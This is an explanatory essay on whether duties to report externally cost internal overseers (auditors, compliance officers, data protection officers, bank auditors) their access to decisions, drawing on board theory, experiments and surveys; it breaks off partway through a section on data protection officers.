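# Do external reporting duties cost internal overseers their access to decisions?

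## Independence, reporting duties and access: what the question means

An internal overseer is someone inside an organisation whose job is to check its conduct or risks. Internal auditors check a company's accounts and controls, compliance officers check whether it meets its legal obligations, and inspectors general check US government agencies. Safety teams at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, check the risks of those models. All of these overseers depend on the people they check for information. An auditor who never hears about a deal cannot question it, and much of what an overseer needs to know is in the emails and meetings of colleagues who may prefer not to share it.

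Some overseers must also report what they find to someone outside the organization. Legislators have an obvious reason to want this, since managers can easily ignore a warning that stays internal. The worry is that colleagues who expect the overseer to pass information on may stop sharing it, leaving the regulator with an informant who knows very little. Critics make a similar complaint about independence in general, arguing that a team shares less with an overseer who is less a part of it.

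### Three arrangements that often travel together

An overseer is independent to the extent that the people under scrutiny cannot hire, pay, instruct or remove them. An internal reporting line is the person or body inside the organisation that the overseer answers to, such as the chief executive or a board committee. An external reporting duty requires the overseer to tell a regulator, a legislature or the public certain things, whether or not management agrees. A right to report externally is weaker than a duty, because a manager can still try to persuade the overseer not to use it.

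The usual position in each occupation, with many local exceptions, looks like this:

| Occupation | Independence | Internal reporting line | External reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Employees, though the board often has a say in hiring and firing the chief auditor | Board audit committee, and the chief executive for administration | Generally none |
| Compliance officers | Employees whom management usually hires and pays | Varies: chief executive, general counsel or board | Narrow ones, such as reports of suspected money laundering |
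| Data protection officers (EU) | Employer may not instruct them or punish them for doing the job | Highest level of management | Must cooperate with the regulator, but no general duty to report the employer |
| Ombudsmen inside organisations | Sit outside the management chain | Head of the organisation or its board | Generally none; they promise confidentiality |
| Company lawyers | Employees, with professional duties to the company as client | Chief legal officer, then the board | In the US, mostly a right to report and not a duty |
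| Bank risk officers | Employees, with some board protection | Chief executive and board risk committee | Few standing duties, though supervisors question them |
| US inspectors general | Agency heads cannot remove those whom the president appoints | Agency head, under loose supervision | Regular reports to Congress |
| Boeing's delegated engineers | Boeing hires and pays them | Boeing managers | To the aviation regulator, for which they act |
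| AI safety teams | Employees | Research leaders, chief executive or a board committee | Usually none of their own; the company owes any reports |
| Embedded evaluators at AI developers | Another organisation employs them, but the company controls their entry | None in the ordinary sense | They publish findings by agreement, often subject to company redactions |

The three arrangements can vary separately. Boeing's engineers must tell the regulator the truth about the designs they approve, but Boeing pays them. An ombudsman is close to the reverse case, with a good deal of independence and a promise of confidentiality instead of a duty to report outside. An inspector general and a corporate auditor differ in all three arrangements and in their legal powers. If agency staff are more guarded with the inspector general, the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences is the cause.

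### What access consists of

Access means that the overseer hears of a matter early, sees the records, attends the decision-making meetings, and gives advice before the decision is final.

European data protection law comes unusually close to writing all four down. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation, obliges organisations to involve their data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. WP29, a working party of the EU's data protection regulators, took this to mean that the officer should be involved at the earliest possible stage and regularly join meetings of senior and middle management. Colleagues should pass on all relevant information in time for the officer to give proper advice, and should consult the officer promptly after a data breach. The officer also needs access to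 the data, to the operations that use it, and to departments such as IT, legal and security. Where managers reject the advice, WP29 recommends that they record why. These are prescriptions, and an organisation can satisfy most of them on paper while holding the real discussions without the officer.

Any one part can be missing while the others are in place. An officer with full rights to inspect records may not learn of a product launch until the day it happens. An officer who attends every meeting may only see people ratify decisions they made the evening before.

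Overseers can lose access when others route around them, which means making a decision or moving information so that the overseer does not learn of it in time to matter. The plainest form is withholding, where a colleague leaves an awkward fact out of a briefing or sends it late. Managers can also hold the meeting without the overseer, or hold a smaller one first. Reorganisation is slower but easier to defend, because there is always some business rationale for moving a team two levels down the hierarchy or splitting it among product groups. The overseer keeps the same title but is no longer invited to the meetings.

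Legal privilege is a more respectable route. In the United States, a court generally cannot force a company to hand over its confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule shields material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. The protection can extend to consultants whom the lawyers hire. This gives a company a reason to run a sensitive inquiry through its lawyers and to involve few people. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators to study how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict their direct contact with the client, and strictly limit which of the client's staff see the conclusions. They also found that lawyers increasingly ask for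 no final report. The security writer Schneier, in *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response*, quotes the abstract of a companion study, based on 69 expert interviews, with much the same findings.

The lawyers are responding to a real risk. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, says that courts have been narrowing the protection for such reports and may treat wide circulation as a sign that a report served business and not litigation. Giving a copy to the engineer who most needs the findings can therefore weaken that protection. Lawyer-directed investigations are also common. Schwarcz and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Interviews cannot show how much security suffers when findings are restricted, and the investigators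 are mostly outside contractors. But the company's own staff are among those who go without the findings, because of the fear that an outsider will read the document.

Softening differs from all of these because the overseer does it. To avoid trouble or keep relations good, the overseer tones down a finding, or gives a warning in conversation that should have been in writing. Access may then look excellent, because colleagues are open with someone who is no longer a threat to them. Researchers who measure only access could therefore mistake a compliant overseer for a well-informed one.

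### The case for a friendlier overseer

The best-known formal treatment of this trade-off concerns company boards. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007), Adams and Ferreira start from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and much of what it knows comes from the chief executive. Their model has four steps.

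1. Shareholders choose a board with some level of independence, *I*, between 0 and 1. The more independent the directors, the less it costs them to challenge the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns which set of projects the company should be looking at, and decides whether to tell the board. There is some chance that the board knows already.
3. The board chooses how intensively to monitor.
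4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. If it fails, the chief executive picks, after hearing the board's advice.

The best project for shareholders is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The chief executive prefers a project a distance *g* away from it, and also gets a private benefit, *b*, from staying in control. The board can find the best project only if it knows which set to search, so a chief executive who withholds this information may get worthless advice. Without advice, the variance of the chief executive's guess is 1/12. With advice, it falls to a smaller figure, *v*, which stays above zero because the board knows that the chief executive is biased and therefore reveals only a range in which the best project lies.

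Information also makes the board more inclined to step in. A board that does not know the relevant set takes control with probability *Ig*². One that does know takes control with probability *I*(*v* + *g*²). Telling the board therefore raises the chance of losing control by *Iv*, and the chief executive tells it only if

(1/12 − *v*) − *Iv*(*b* − *v*) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is the gain from better advice. The second term is the added chance of losing control multiplied by the net cost of losing it, which is *b* less a small consolation: an informed board at least makes a more accurate choice. If *b* is larger than *v*, sharing stops once independence passes the threshold

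*I* = (1/12 − *v*) / [*v*(*b* − *v*)].

In an example with made-up values, a bias of 0.05 gives a *v* of about 0.016 under the model's formulas. A chief executive who values control at 8 then shares information with any board whose independence is below about 0.53 and tells a more independent board nothing. One who values control at less than about 4.2 shares even with a fully independent board. In the model, then, chief executives stay silent only if the board is independent enough and they care a great deal about not being overruled.

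If the threshold is 1 or more, shareholders who understand this appoint a fully independent board, and the chief executive still tells it everything. If the threshold is lower, they may limit the board's independence to exactly that level, which produces the friendly board of the title. Or they may decide that getting the information would mean giving up too much independence, and appoint a fully independent board knowing that the chief executive will not confide in it. Adams and Ferreira also consider giving advising and monitoring to separate boards, as German companies do with their management and supervisory boards. The chief executive then shares information freely with the advisers, provided that they do not pass it on, but shares it with the monitors only when control is worth little.

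The model fits internal overseers imperfectly. It includes no regulator, and the chief executive's fear is that the board will take over the decision, so the model bears on independence and applies to external reporting only by analogy. Some overseers also have no advice that managers want, which gives managers little reason to talk to them. Most important, the chief executive in the model is not punished for withholding information. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that a board could in principle impose a penalty, but they set this aside because busy directors may not know what they should have been told. An inspector with a right to documents and time to read them is better placed to find out.

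### The case for a tougher one

Later theorists modelled boards that can find things out for themselves. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) models a board made up of monitors, who try to uncover what the chief executive knows, and advisers, who look for new information. Adding monitors makes the board more likely to learn what the chief executive knows without being told, but the board then finds less new information of its own.

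*Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) compares the two channels. In its model, the chief executive wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. A friendly board partly shares that preference, while an antagonistic board wants to invest less than shareholders would. Friendliness here describes what directors want; in the earlier model it mainly meant a reluctance to challenge. Friendly boards learn more from talking to the chief executive, but antagonistic boards investigate more because they have more to lose from relying on a report they distrust.

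When the chief executive's knowledge is precise, shareholders do best with a board that leans friendly or neutral, because the chief executive has a lot to tell it. When that knowledge is poor, they do better with a board that leans antagonistic or neutral. If the board can commit in advance to how it will act on each possible report, communication improves at any given level of friendliness, and shareholders no longer gain from appointing a friendly board. This matters for the design of oversight jobs because predictable responses can partly replace friendliness.

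In *Biased Boards*, a plain-language account of the same research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three economists add that boards should be less friendly the more easily they can acquire information. This is a reason to expect independence to do less harm where overseers have strong rights to records, because they rely less on what people tell them in confidence.

### When what the company finds can hurt it

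External reporting enters the theory through a separate argument. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argues that making companies pay for their employees' crimes can lead the companies to look less hard for those crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restate the argument. Internal policing deters some wrongdoing, which lowers the amount a company expects to pay, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of the remaining wrongdoing, which raises that amount.

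In their example, a company's agents commit five offences if nobody monitors them, each with a one-in-five chance of detection. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. If the fine for each offence is *F*, the company expects to pay *F* without monitoring and 1.5*F* with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. The company therefore does not monitor, and a bigger fine would only widen the gap between the two amounts.

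In a later example, the authors change the numbers so that a company that monitors still has two offences, each with a one-in-three chance of detection. Its expected penalty falls to two-thirds of *F*, and it will monitor if the cost is low enough, though still less than society would want. The authors propose reducing the penalty for companies that monitor, investigate and report. If the reduction is large enough, finding an offence no longer leaves the company worse off.

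Arlen and Kraakman note that the mechanism can work without a formal reporting duty, as long as the government might obtain the evidence. Their example is the investment firm Princeton Newport, where investigators used the firm's own trading records and taped phone calls against it. A duty to report makes disclosure more certain and so should strengthen the effect. Such a company hires fewer overseers or gives them less to look at, which differs from the damage in the board models because the company has no need to hide anything from its overseer.

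The evidence that companies behave this way is mixed. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), a news report on the privilege research, describes lawyers restricting written reports after a court ordered a company to give its forensic findings to the people suing it. Some interviewees in the research feared that this would discourage good security work, yet they generally thought that the benefits of preventing attacks far outweighed the risk of having documents used against the company. What people say in interviews about their own prudence should be given somewhat less weight. Still, their answers are consistent with companies that keep looking for security problems but become careful about what they write down.

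### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how these arguments interact. A manager has a problem that an overseer could help with. The overseer's advice is worth 10 to the manager, but the manager loses 100 if the overseer reports the problem outside. A manager who hides the problem forgoes the advice but, for now, avoids the loss.

| Situation | Expected value of sharing | Expected value of hiding | What the manager does |
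|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of an outside report | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | Shares |
| 20% chance of an outside report | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 | Hides |
| 20% chance, and hiding is caught 30% of the time at a cost of 50 | −10 | −15 | Shares |
| 20% chance, no penalty for hiding, but the overseer finds 60% of hidden matters unaided | −10 | 0.6 × −20 = −12 | Shares |

With no penalty and no investigation, the manager stops disclosing once the chance of a report passes 10%. The penalty in the third row raises this threshold to 25%. In the fourth row, concealment carries no penalty, but the manager still discloses because the matter will probably come out anyway and the advice is at least useful.

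Suppose the overseer in the second row quietly lets most matters go, so that the actual chance of a report falls from 20% to 5%. The manager starts sharing, and the regulator hears of one matter in twenty instead of none. In the third row, where the overseer is stricter and there is a penalty for concealment, it hears of one in five. The regulator therefore learns more from a lenient overseer than from a strict one whom everybody avoids, and it learns most from a strict one with some power over concealment.

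So theory alone cannot establish whether an external reporting duty reduces an overseer's access. That depends on how much managers value the overseer's advice, how likely a report is, how much damage it would do, and what happens to people who hide things. A new duty may change several of these at once, because a legislature can add rights to documents and penalties for obstruction in the same law.

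### What good evidence would look like

A direct test would measure access to each important decision within the overseer's remit: when work on it began and when the overseer learned of it, whether the overseer attended the meeting that settled it, how fully and quickly colleagues answered requests for records, and whether the overseer's advice arrived while someone could still act on it. The researcher would then compare overseers who differ in their external duty and little else, or follow the same overseers before and after a duty was introduced. To check whether overseers soften their findings, the study would also need to compare early drafts with final versions. An experiment could test how managers respond by describing the same problem and the same overseer to every participant and varying only whether the overseer must report externally.

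Most studies measure something other than access. Adams and Ferreira concede that their model's implications for how much information managers share with directors would be difficult to test. They suggest studying how board independence and monitoring vary with the private benefits of being chief executive, which could support the model without observing what managers tell directors. Other researchers count results such as accounting errors or loan losses, which depend on the overseer's skill and on luck as well as on access. Surveys come closer to measuring access, but the respondents are usually the overseers, who may not know about decisions that colleagues kept them out of.

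## Internal auditors

Internal auditors test whether an organisation's controls work. They may sample payments to see whether the right people approved them, check who can change the figures in an accounting system, or look at how a bank measures its own risks. They write up the problems, recommend changes, and later check whether managers have made them. External auditors, who give an opinion on the published accounts, work for a separate firm.

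Internal auditors also find fraud and hear about it from others. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, cites a 2012 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which internal audit was the first to detect 14.4% of the frauds studied. Eller also cites a 2003 survey by Read and Rama in which 71% of chief internal auditors had recently received a whistleblower complaint. Auditors therefore have sources of information beyond what the managers they audit choose to tell them.

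The head of internal audit usually has two bosses. The audit committee, a group of directors on the board, receives the findings, while an executive such as the chief executive or finance chief handles administration, including the department's budget and staffing. The committee can offer some protection against an angry executive, but less effectively if that executive also evaluates the audit head's performance. Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, analysed a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries. Worldwide, boards and managers were about equally likely to have the final word on that evaluation. In North America, managers had it in 61% of cases, though audit committees often reviewed their evaluations. Rittenberg wants the board to have the final say on hiring and removing the head of internal audit.

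Few internal auditors have a duty to report outside the organisation, so most research on them compares reporting to the board with reporting to management. That comparison is still useful here because executives lose control of a problem when an auditor reports it to the board, much as they would if the auditor reported it to a regulator, though they have less to fear from a report to the board.

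### Reporting to the board or to management

The usual argument for reporting to the audit committee is that auditors can speak more freely to directors than to the executives whose work they check. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors assessed the risk of fraud, and the researchers varied the level of risk and whether the assessment would go to the audit committee or to management. The researchers also surveyed the auditors about how they saw their position.

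Contrary to what the usual argument predicts, auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the audit committee than when they had to report it to management, and this led them to give the committee lower risk assessments. Breaking the assessment of fraud risk into parts, which was meant to sharpen auditors' judgement, did not bring the expected benefits.

Norman and colleagues conclude that the audit committee itself can threaten an auditor's independence. One plausible reason is that a high risk rating embarrasses executives in front of the directors, and the auditor must keep working with those executives. If management hears first, it can fix the problem quietly. The directors may also ask why the auditors did not notice the problem sooner.

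The auditors in this experiment had all the information they needed, and the lower ratings came from auditors softening their judgments. In a real company, a researcher who saw only the reports that reached the committee could easily blame managers for hiding the problem instead.

Many companies use internal audit to train promising employees for a short time before they move into management. An auditor who hopes to join a department soon has a reason to audit it leniently.

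Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The auditors rated the risks and recommended for or against it. When internal audit was a training post for future managers, auditors who reported to management rated the risks closer to what management wanted. Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings. Auditors in training posts also gave more favourable recommendations. The researchers were surprised that auditors recommended the investment more strongly to the committee than to management, a result consistent with the fraud experiment.

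Hoos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in which auditors were less objective when they expected to move into senior management. Giving the board more power over those promotions also reduced their objectivity, perhaps because ambitious auditors wanted to please the board too. If so, moving control over an overseer's career from executives to directors may not make the overseer any bolder, because the overseer would fear displeasing the directors instead.

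Eller's own experiment tested whether auditors would report a fraud they had already found. It varied whether the auditor was in line for a management job and whether the fraud amounted to 1% or 30% of the company's net income. Auditors in line for such a job were less likely to report the fraud to their superior. The size of the fraud did not affect how likely auditors were to report it, although they regarded the larger one as more serious. They agreed that reporting was the auditor's responsibility, whatever the auditor's prospects. Eller takes this as a sign that they understood their duty and were responding to an incentive.

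Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, expected career auditors to judge fraud and control risks more severely than trainees, particularly when they reported to the audit committee chair rather than the finance chief. The study found neither difference. In all of these studies, auditors responded to a written case, and its details may have affected their answers a good deal. The studies give reasonable support to the idea that auditors adjust their judgements to protect their careers, but much weaker support to any general rule about which reporting line makes them more candid.

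Auditors may also soften findings about work they helped with. De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, gave 117 certified internal auditors in Australia a scenario about a large construction company whose risk procedures had broken down. In some versions, the auditor had been heavily involved in managing risk, including tasks the profession advises auditors to avoid, such as deciding how to respond to a risk. In others, the auditor had done little more than check other people's work. Heavy involvement made the auditors less willing to tell the audit committee about the breakdown. A strong relationship with the committee made no apparent difference.

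Internal auditors can gain access by helping to run a process, which is one of the surest ways to hear about it early. An auditor who helped design the risk procedures knows far more about them than one who arrives a year later, but reporting that the procedures failed means admitting partial responsibility.

The subject of a finding may also affect how severely auditors rate it. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, a 2018 experiment, internal auditors were less likely to call a flaw in a company's controls a material weakness, the most serious grade, when it concerned the "tone at the top" (the example that senior leaders set) than when it concerned a specific process. Some of this reluctance may be honest doubt, because poor leadership is harder to document than a missing signature. Even so, the committee is less likely to get a severe warning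 about the people who have the most influence over the auditor's job.

### Writing for readers outside the company

Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2015) came closer to testing an external duty. Their experiment asked practising internal auditors to assess fraud risk and control risk, the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or catch an error. The auditors worked under one of four arrangements:

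- Internal audit published nothing, as is normal now.
- It published a description of its activities.
- It published an assurance report, in which the auditors vouch for the company's internal controls.
- It published both.

Within each arrangement, the chief auditor reported mainly to management or mainly to the chair of the audit committee.

Auditors gave higher fraud risk ratings when they had to publish an assurance report, with or without a description of how many audits they had carried out. The description alone had no such effect. Outside readers seem to make auditors more cautious when the auditors must take responsibility for a conclusion, which the description does not require.

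The internal reporting line also mattered. Auditors whose chief reported mainly to the committee chair rated control risk higher, and they rated fraud risk higher too, though that effect was marginally significant. This is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings that Norman and colleagues found. Perhaps a committee can raise or lower ratings, depending on whether auditors expect the directors to back them or blame them, but the two experiments do not establish this.

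Higher ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate. Auditors whose conclusions will be public have a reason to overstate risks, because outsiders are more likely to complain about a missed fraud than an unnecessary warning. Still, the result counts against the idea that outside reporting generally makes overseers timid.

The experiment did not test what colleagues would do. The researchers supplied the facts, whereas auditors in a company would have to get them from managers who also knew about the public report. In theory, some of those managers would say less if they feared the report more than they valued the auditor's help. The experiment therefore captures a likely benefit of an external duty but not the drawback that critics worry about.

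### What happens when auditors resist

Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Rittenberg surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). They also held interviews and focus groups. The Wisconsin School of Business (2015), in *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings*, summarised the results:

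- Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding.
- 49% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area.
- Nearly 32% said that someone had directed them to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

IIA Netherlands, the Dutch branch of the Institute of Internal Auditors, also cites the book as reporting that 17.2% had been ordered three or more times to omit or change a finding.

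The 49% figure bears more directly on access than the 55% figure, which has attracted the most attention. An auditor who removes a finding from a report is softening it under pressure, but still knows what the finding was. An auditor who stays out of a risky area may never learn that there was anything to find. Both figures count instructions, including some that auditors refused. Miller and Rittenberg also warn that some of these disputes are disagreements about the facts or how much they matter, and that the line between ordinary argument and improper pressure is not always clear.

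The worldwide survey produced lower numbers. Rittenberg reports that 23% of internal auditors of all ranks had at some time been ordered to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among audit heads, about 29% reported such pressure. Geography does not explain the gap with the North American survey, because the share of auditors reporting pressure was between 25% and 31% in every region except East Asia and the Pacific. The questions differed somewhat, and a short survey on political pressure may have attracted auditors who had experienced it. It is safer to say that such orders are common than to rely on the 55% figure.

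Of the audit heads who had felt this pressure, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 12% the board and 6% the audit committee. Junior auditors most often named their own department (44%). Rittenberg suggests innocent explanations, such as inexperienced staff raising trivial issues or writing unclear drafts. But departments may also drop some findings before the head of audit has to defend them.

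Executives can also punish an auditor by cutting off contact. In slides about the study, Miller describes an audit head who ignored an executive and took an issue to the board, and whom the company then excluded from key executive meetings. Miller also lists restricted access to information, the silent treatment and a reputation for not being a team player among the consequences that auditors suffered. In another case, an executive swayed the final conclusion by giving the chief executive and the board a version of events before the auditor could present the results.

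Rittenberg's worldwide figures suggest that exclusion is not rare. When the survey asked what had happened to auditors or members of their team who stood their ground, 33% reported exclusion from meetings, 18% lost opportunities, and 4% budget cuts. Only 1% reported a demotion and 1% a pay cut. Some of those who chose "other" described less communication from executives. The share of individual auditors excluded from meetings could be lower than 33%, since the question covered the whole team. Even so, exclusion was far more common than the formal penalties. It is easy for managers to exclude an auditor and to explain it away by saying that the meeting was only for the core group or that somebody forgot to send the invitation.

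Internal auditors can be excluded without going to a regulator. Miller's audit head lost a place at executive meetings because of an internal report to the directors, so removing an external duty would not remove the motive for exclusion. The surveys do not compare auditors who have an external duty with those who do not, so we cannot tell from them whether the exclusion would have been worse if the auditor had gone to a regulator.

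Fear of outsiders does appear in the accounts of company lawyers. Miller describes a chief executive who, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the audit head so as to avoid direct knowledge of the problem. IIA Netherlands quotes the book's warning that a company's top lawyer may not want a record that an opponent could obtain in a lawsuit. Rittenberg told FM magazine, in *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015), that auditors felt pressure not to share a finding with certain people, so that those people could plausibly deny knowing about it. Here the auditor has the information but the executives avoid receiving it, so the auditor still loses the chance to influence the decision.

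Support from the board can help. Miller describes an audit at a large government agency that began with a question about profit sharing and grew into a fraud inquiry. Some disputed whether this work was within the audit's scope, and the board's support was critical to finishing it. FM magazine reports a case from the book in which the technology director of a major US retailer wanted key findings deleted from a report on control problems. The audit head still managed to report them, and credited the quality of the audit work. These are the auditors' own accounts, but they show that executives who resist an audit do not always succeed.

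Some auditors avoid the conflict by taking the top manager's side. For *Internal auditors' roles*, Roussy (2013) interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. They saw themselves as helpers, who guided managers and supported the organisation's performance, and as protectors, a role Roussy divides into "protective shield" and "keeper of secrets". They believed that they should serve the top manager and the organisation first, and put the top manager ahead of audit committee members. Roussy calls their flexible idea of independence "grey independence".

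These auditors kept secrets, so someone must have confided in them. They may well have had better access than a stricter auditor would have had, but the committee could not count on hearing what they learned. Interviews with auditors in one province cannot show how often auditors get access in return for keeping secrets.

### Internal auditors and bank supervisors

Internal auditors in banks regularly deal with an outside authority. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, sets international banking standards. Its June 2012 guidance on internal audit replaced a 2001 document and drew on lessons from the financial crisis (Basel Committee, 2012). Under the current text, *Internal audit and control frameworks* (Basel Committee, 2026), supervisors should communicate regularly with a bank's internal auditors about the risks they see and the bank's response to known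 weaknesses.

Bank supervisors and internal auditors should meet periodically to discuss the auditors' findings, recommendations and plans. Supervisors decide case by case whether senior managers should attend, and they may ask for internal audit reports. This is less than a general duty to report everything, and the supervisor normally initiates contact. But a bank manager under this arrangement has to assume that anything the auditor learns could reach the supervisor.

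The Committee pairs this contact with strong rights to information. Internal auditors should be able to speak directly to any member of staff and have "full and unconditional access" to the bank's records, including the minutes of its decision-making bodies. Senior managers should tell them early about new products, projects and operational changes. Supervisors may also share information with the auditors, who could learn things their colleagues had not told them.

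Managers who exclude the auditor from decisions also risk action by the supervisor. Supervisors should regularly assess whether internal audit has enough standing in the bank, report any weaknesses to the board and require the bank to fix them. Weaknesses may also affect how risky the supervisor considers the bank. When a head of internal audit leaves, the bank should promptly tell the supervisor, who should consider meeting the former head to discuss the reasons. At that meeting, an auditor whom managers had forced out could explain why.

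Unlike the Committee's standards, these are guidelines, and the Committee does not formally assess whether countries follow them. It also recognises that closer contact has risks, and asks supervisors and auditors to make sure the contact does not undermine their independence or status.

The closest evidence on how banks view this contact predates the guidance. Supervisors gathered information on 71 banks in 13 countries for the Basel Committee's *Internal audit in banks and the supervisor's relationship with auditors* (2002). The banks thought that whistleblowing by internal auditors would compromise the auditors' function. They believed that the board and, in many countries, the external auditors were responsible for telling the supervisor.

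Yet supervisors were already consulting internal auditors about their findings and reading their reports. The internal audit departments also said they could work and report internally without interference from management. Perhaps banks accepted scheduled conversations and objected only to auditors going to the supervisor unprompted. A bank can prepare for a scheduled meeting, and its managers will usually know what the auditor will raise.

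The survey is weak evidence that contact with supervisors did no harm. It relied on what the supervisors already knew, supplemented by interviews with internal auditors and others at the banks, and the Committee itself warned that the answers might be somewhat biased. An auditor might not know that colleagues were hiding things, or might hesitate to tell a supervisor. The survey also didn't compare what staff told auditors before and after regular contact began. It did find that banks were increasingly using separate compliance departments to assess whether they obeyed laws and regulations.

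## Compliance officers and data protection officers

Banks in most countries must tell the authorities about customers they suspect of laundering money, and one employee often decides whom to report. This employee usually works in compliance and has a legal duty that internal auditors rarely have. Data protection officers in the European Union also deal with an outside authority, though they have no general duty to report their employer to it.

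### From a suspicion to a report

Money laundering usually means moving criminal money around until it looks legitimate, for example by passing drug revenue through the accounts of a restaurant. In a British bank, the process for reporting it goes roughly like this:

1. Software flags an unusual payment, or an employee notices something odd, such as a shop whose cash deposits have suddenly tripled.
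2. An employee who suspects laundering tells the bank's nominated officer. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, keeping quiet is a crime, and telling the officer fulfils the employee's duty.
3. The officer checks the account's history and the bank's file on the customer, and may question the banker who looks after the account.
4. The officer closes the case or files a suspicious activity report with the National Crime Agency. An officer who suspects laundering and files nothing also commits a crime, whatever the bank's managers would prefer.
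5. If the bank still wants to make the payment, the officer asks the agency for consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal holds up the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend.

Staff must not tip off the customer. Revealing that a report exists is a crime if it is likely to harm an investigation, so staff give a vague answer when a customer asks about a late payment. American banks file their reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), normally within 30 days of detecting the problem, and may not tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report.

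The threat of prosecution gives colleagues a strong reason to go to the officer early. They also have less to fear from a report about a customer than from one about themselves, although a banker may lose a client over it. A banker who has ignored warning signs for a year has more to fear, because a report will show that the bank was late.

The ban on tipping off may also strain relations. Anyone who knows about a report could accidentally reveal it, so the officer has good reason to tell few people. The banker who answered the officer's questions may never learn the outcome, and still has to make excuses to the client. Some bankers may therefore hesitate to ask for advice about a doubtful customer. There is little evidence on this, because researchers have mostly studied the reports that banks file, not the conversations beforehand. The officer can still learn a good deal from the monitoring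 software without anyone's help.

### Crying wolf

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006; journal version 2011) shows how penalties for failing to report can also be excessive. In its model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering. The bank then decides whether to report it, but cannot tell the government how strong its suspicion is. The government investigates some transactions and fines the bank for any laundering it failed to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

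Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. These and the other numbers in the example are invented, but the formulas are from the model. The signal marks 180 transactions as suspicious, of which half are laundering. The other 820 look clean, but ten of them are laundering too. If the government uncovers the truth about one in ten unreported transactions, the expected fine for staying silent about a clean-looking one is

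(10/820) × (1/10) × *F* = *F*/820,

where *F* is the fine. If filing a report costs the bank 1, it pays to report even the clean-looking transactions once *F* is above 820. The government then receives 1,000 reports, of which one in ten is about laundering, and it would do just as well by picking transactions at random. A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs 0.5 per transaction, the bank does not bother to monitor unless the fine is at least about 76. Between the two limits, it reports only the 180 suspicious transactions.

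The upper limit falls as the government investigates more. If it uncovers the truth about one in five unreported transactions, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of 410. Takáts therefore argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, since the government will already be investigating harder. Another remedy in the paper is to charge banks a fee for each report. In the example, doubling the cost of a report would double the upper limit.

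American figures from the period fit the model. According to Takáts, FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, and FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports regardless of whether the transactions were suspicious. The prosecution figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, and so would leave out a drug trafficking case that began with a bank's report.

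Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money laundering authority to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up with action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so the banks were not only protecting themselves. Both results could be right, since an inspection, unlike a fine, lets inspectors look at how a bank chooses what to report.

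The model treats the bank as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the colleagues on whom the officer depends. But it suggests how heavy fines could reduce the officer's access. If fines lead an officer to report even weak suspicions, asking the officer about a customer who is probably innocent becomes risky, and a banker who only wants advice may not ask. Lowering the fines could then improve both the reports and the officer's information.

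### Data protection officers on paper

An organisation in the EU must have a data protection officer if it is a public body, or if its main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the officer reports to top management, and the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss or punish them for doing it. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that countries may add to this protection, as Germany does by requiring a serious reason for any dismissal.

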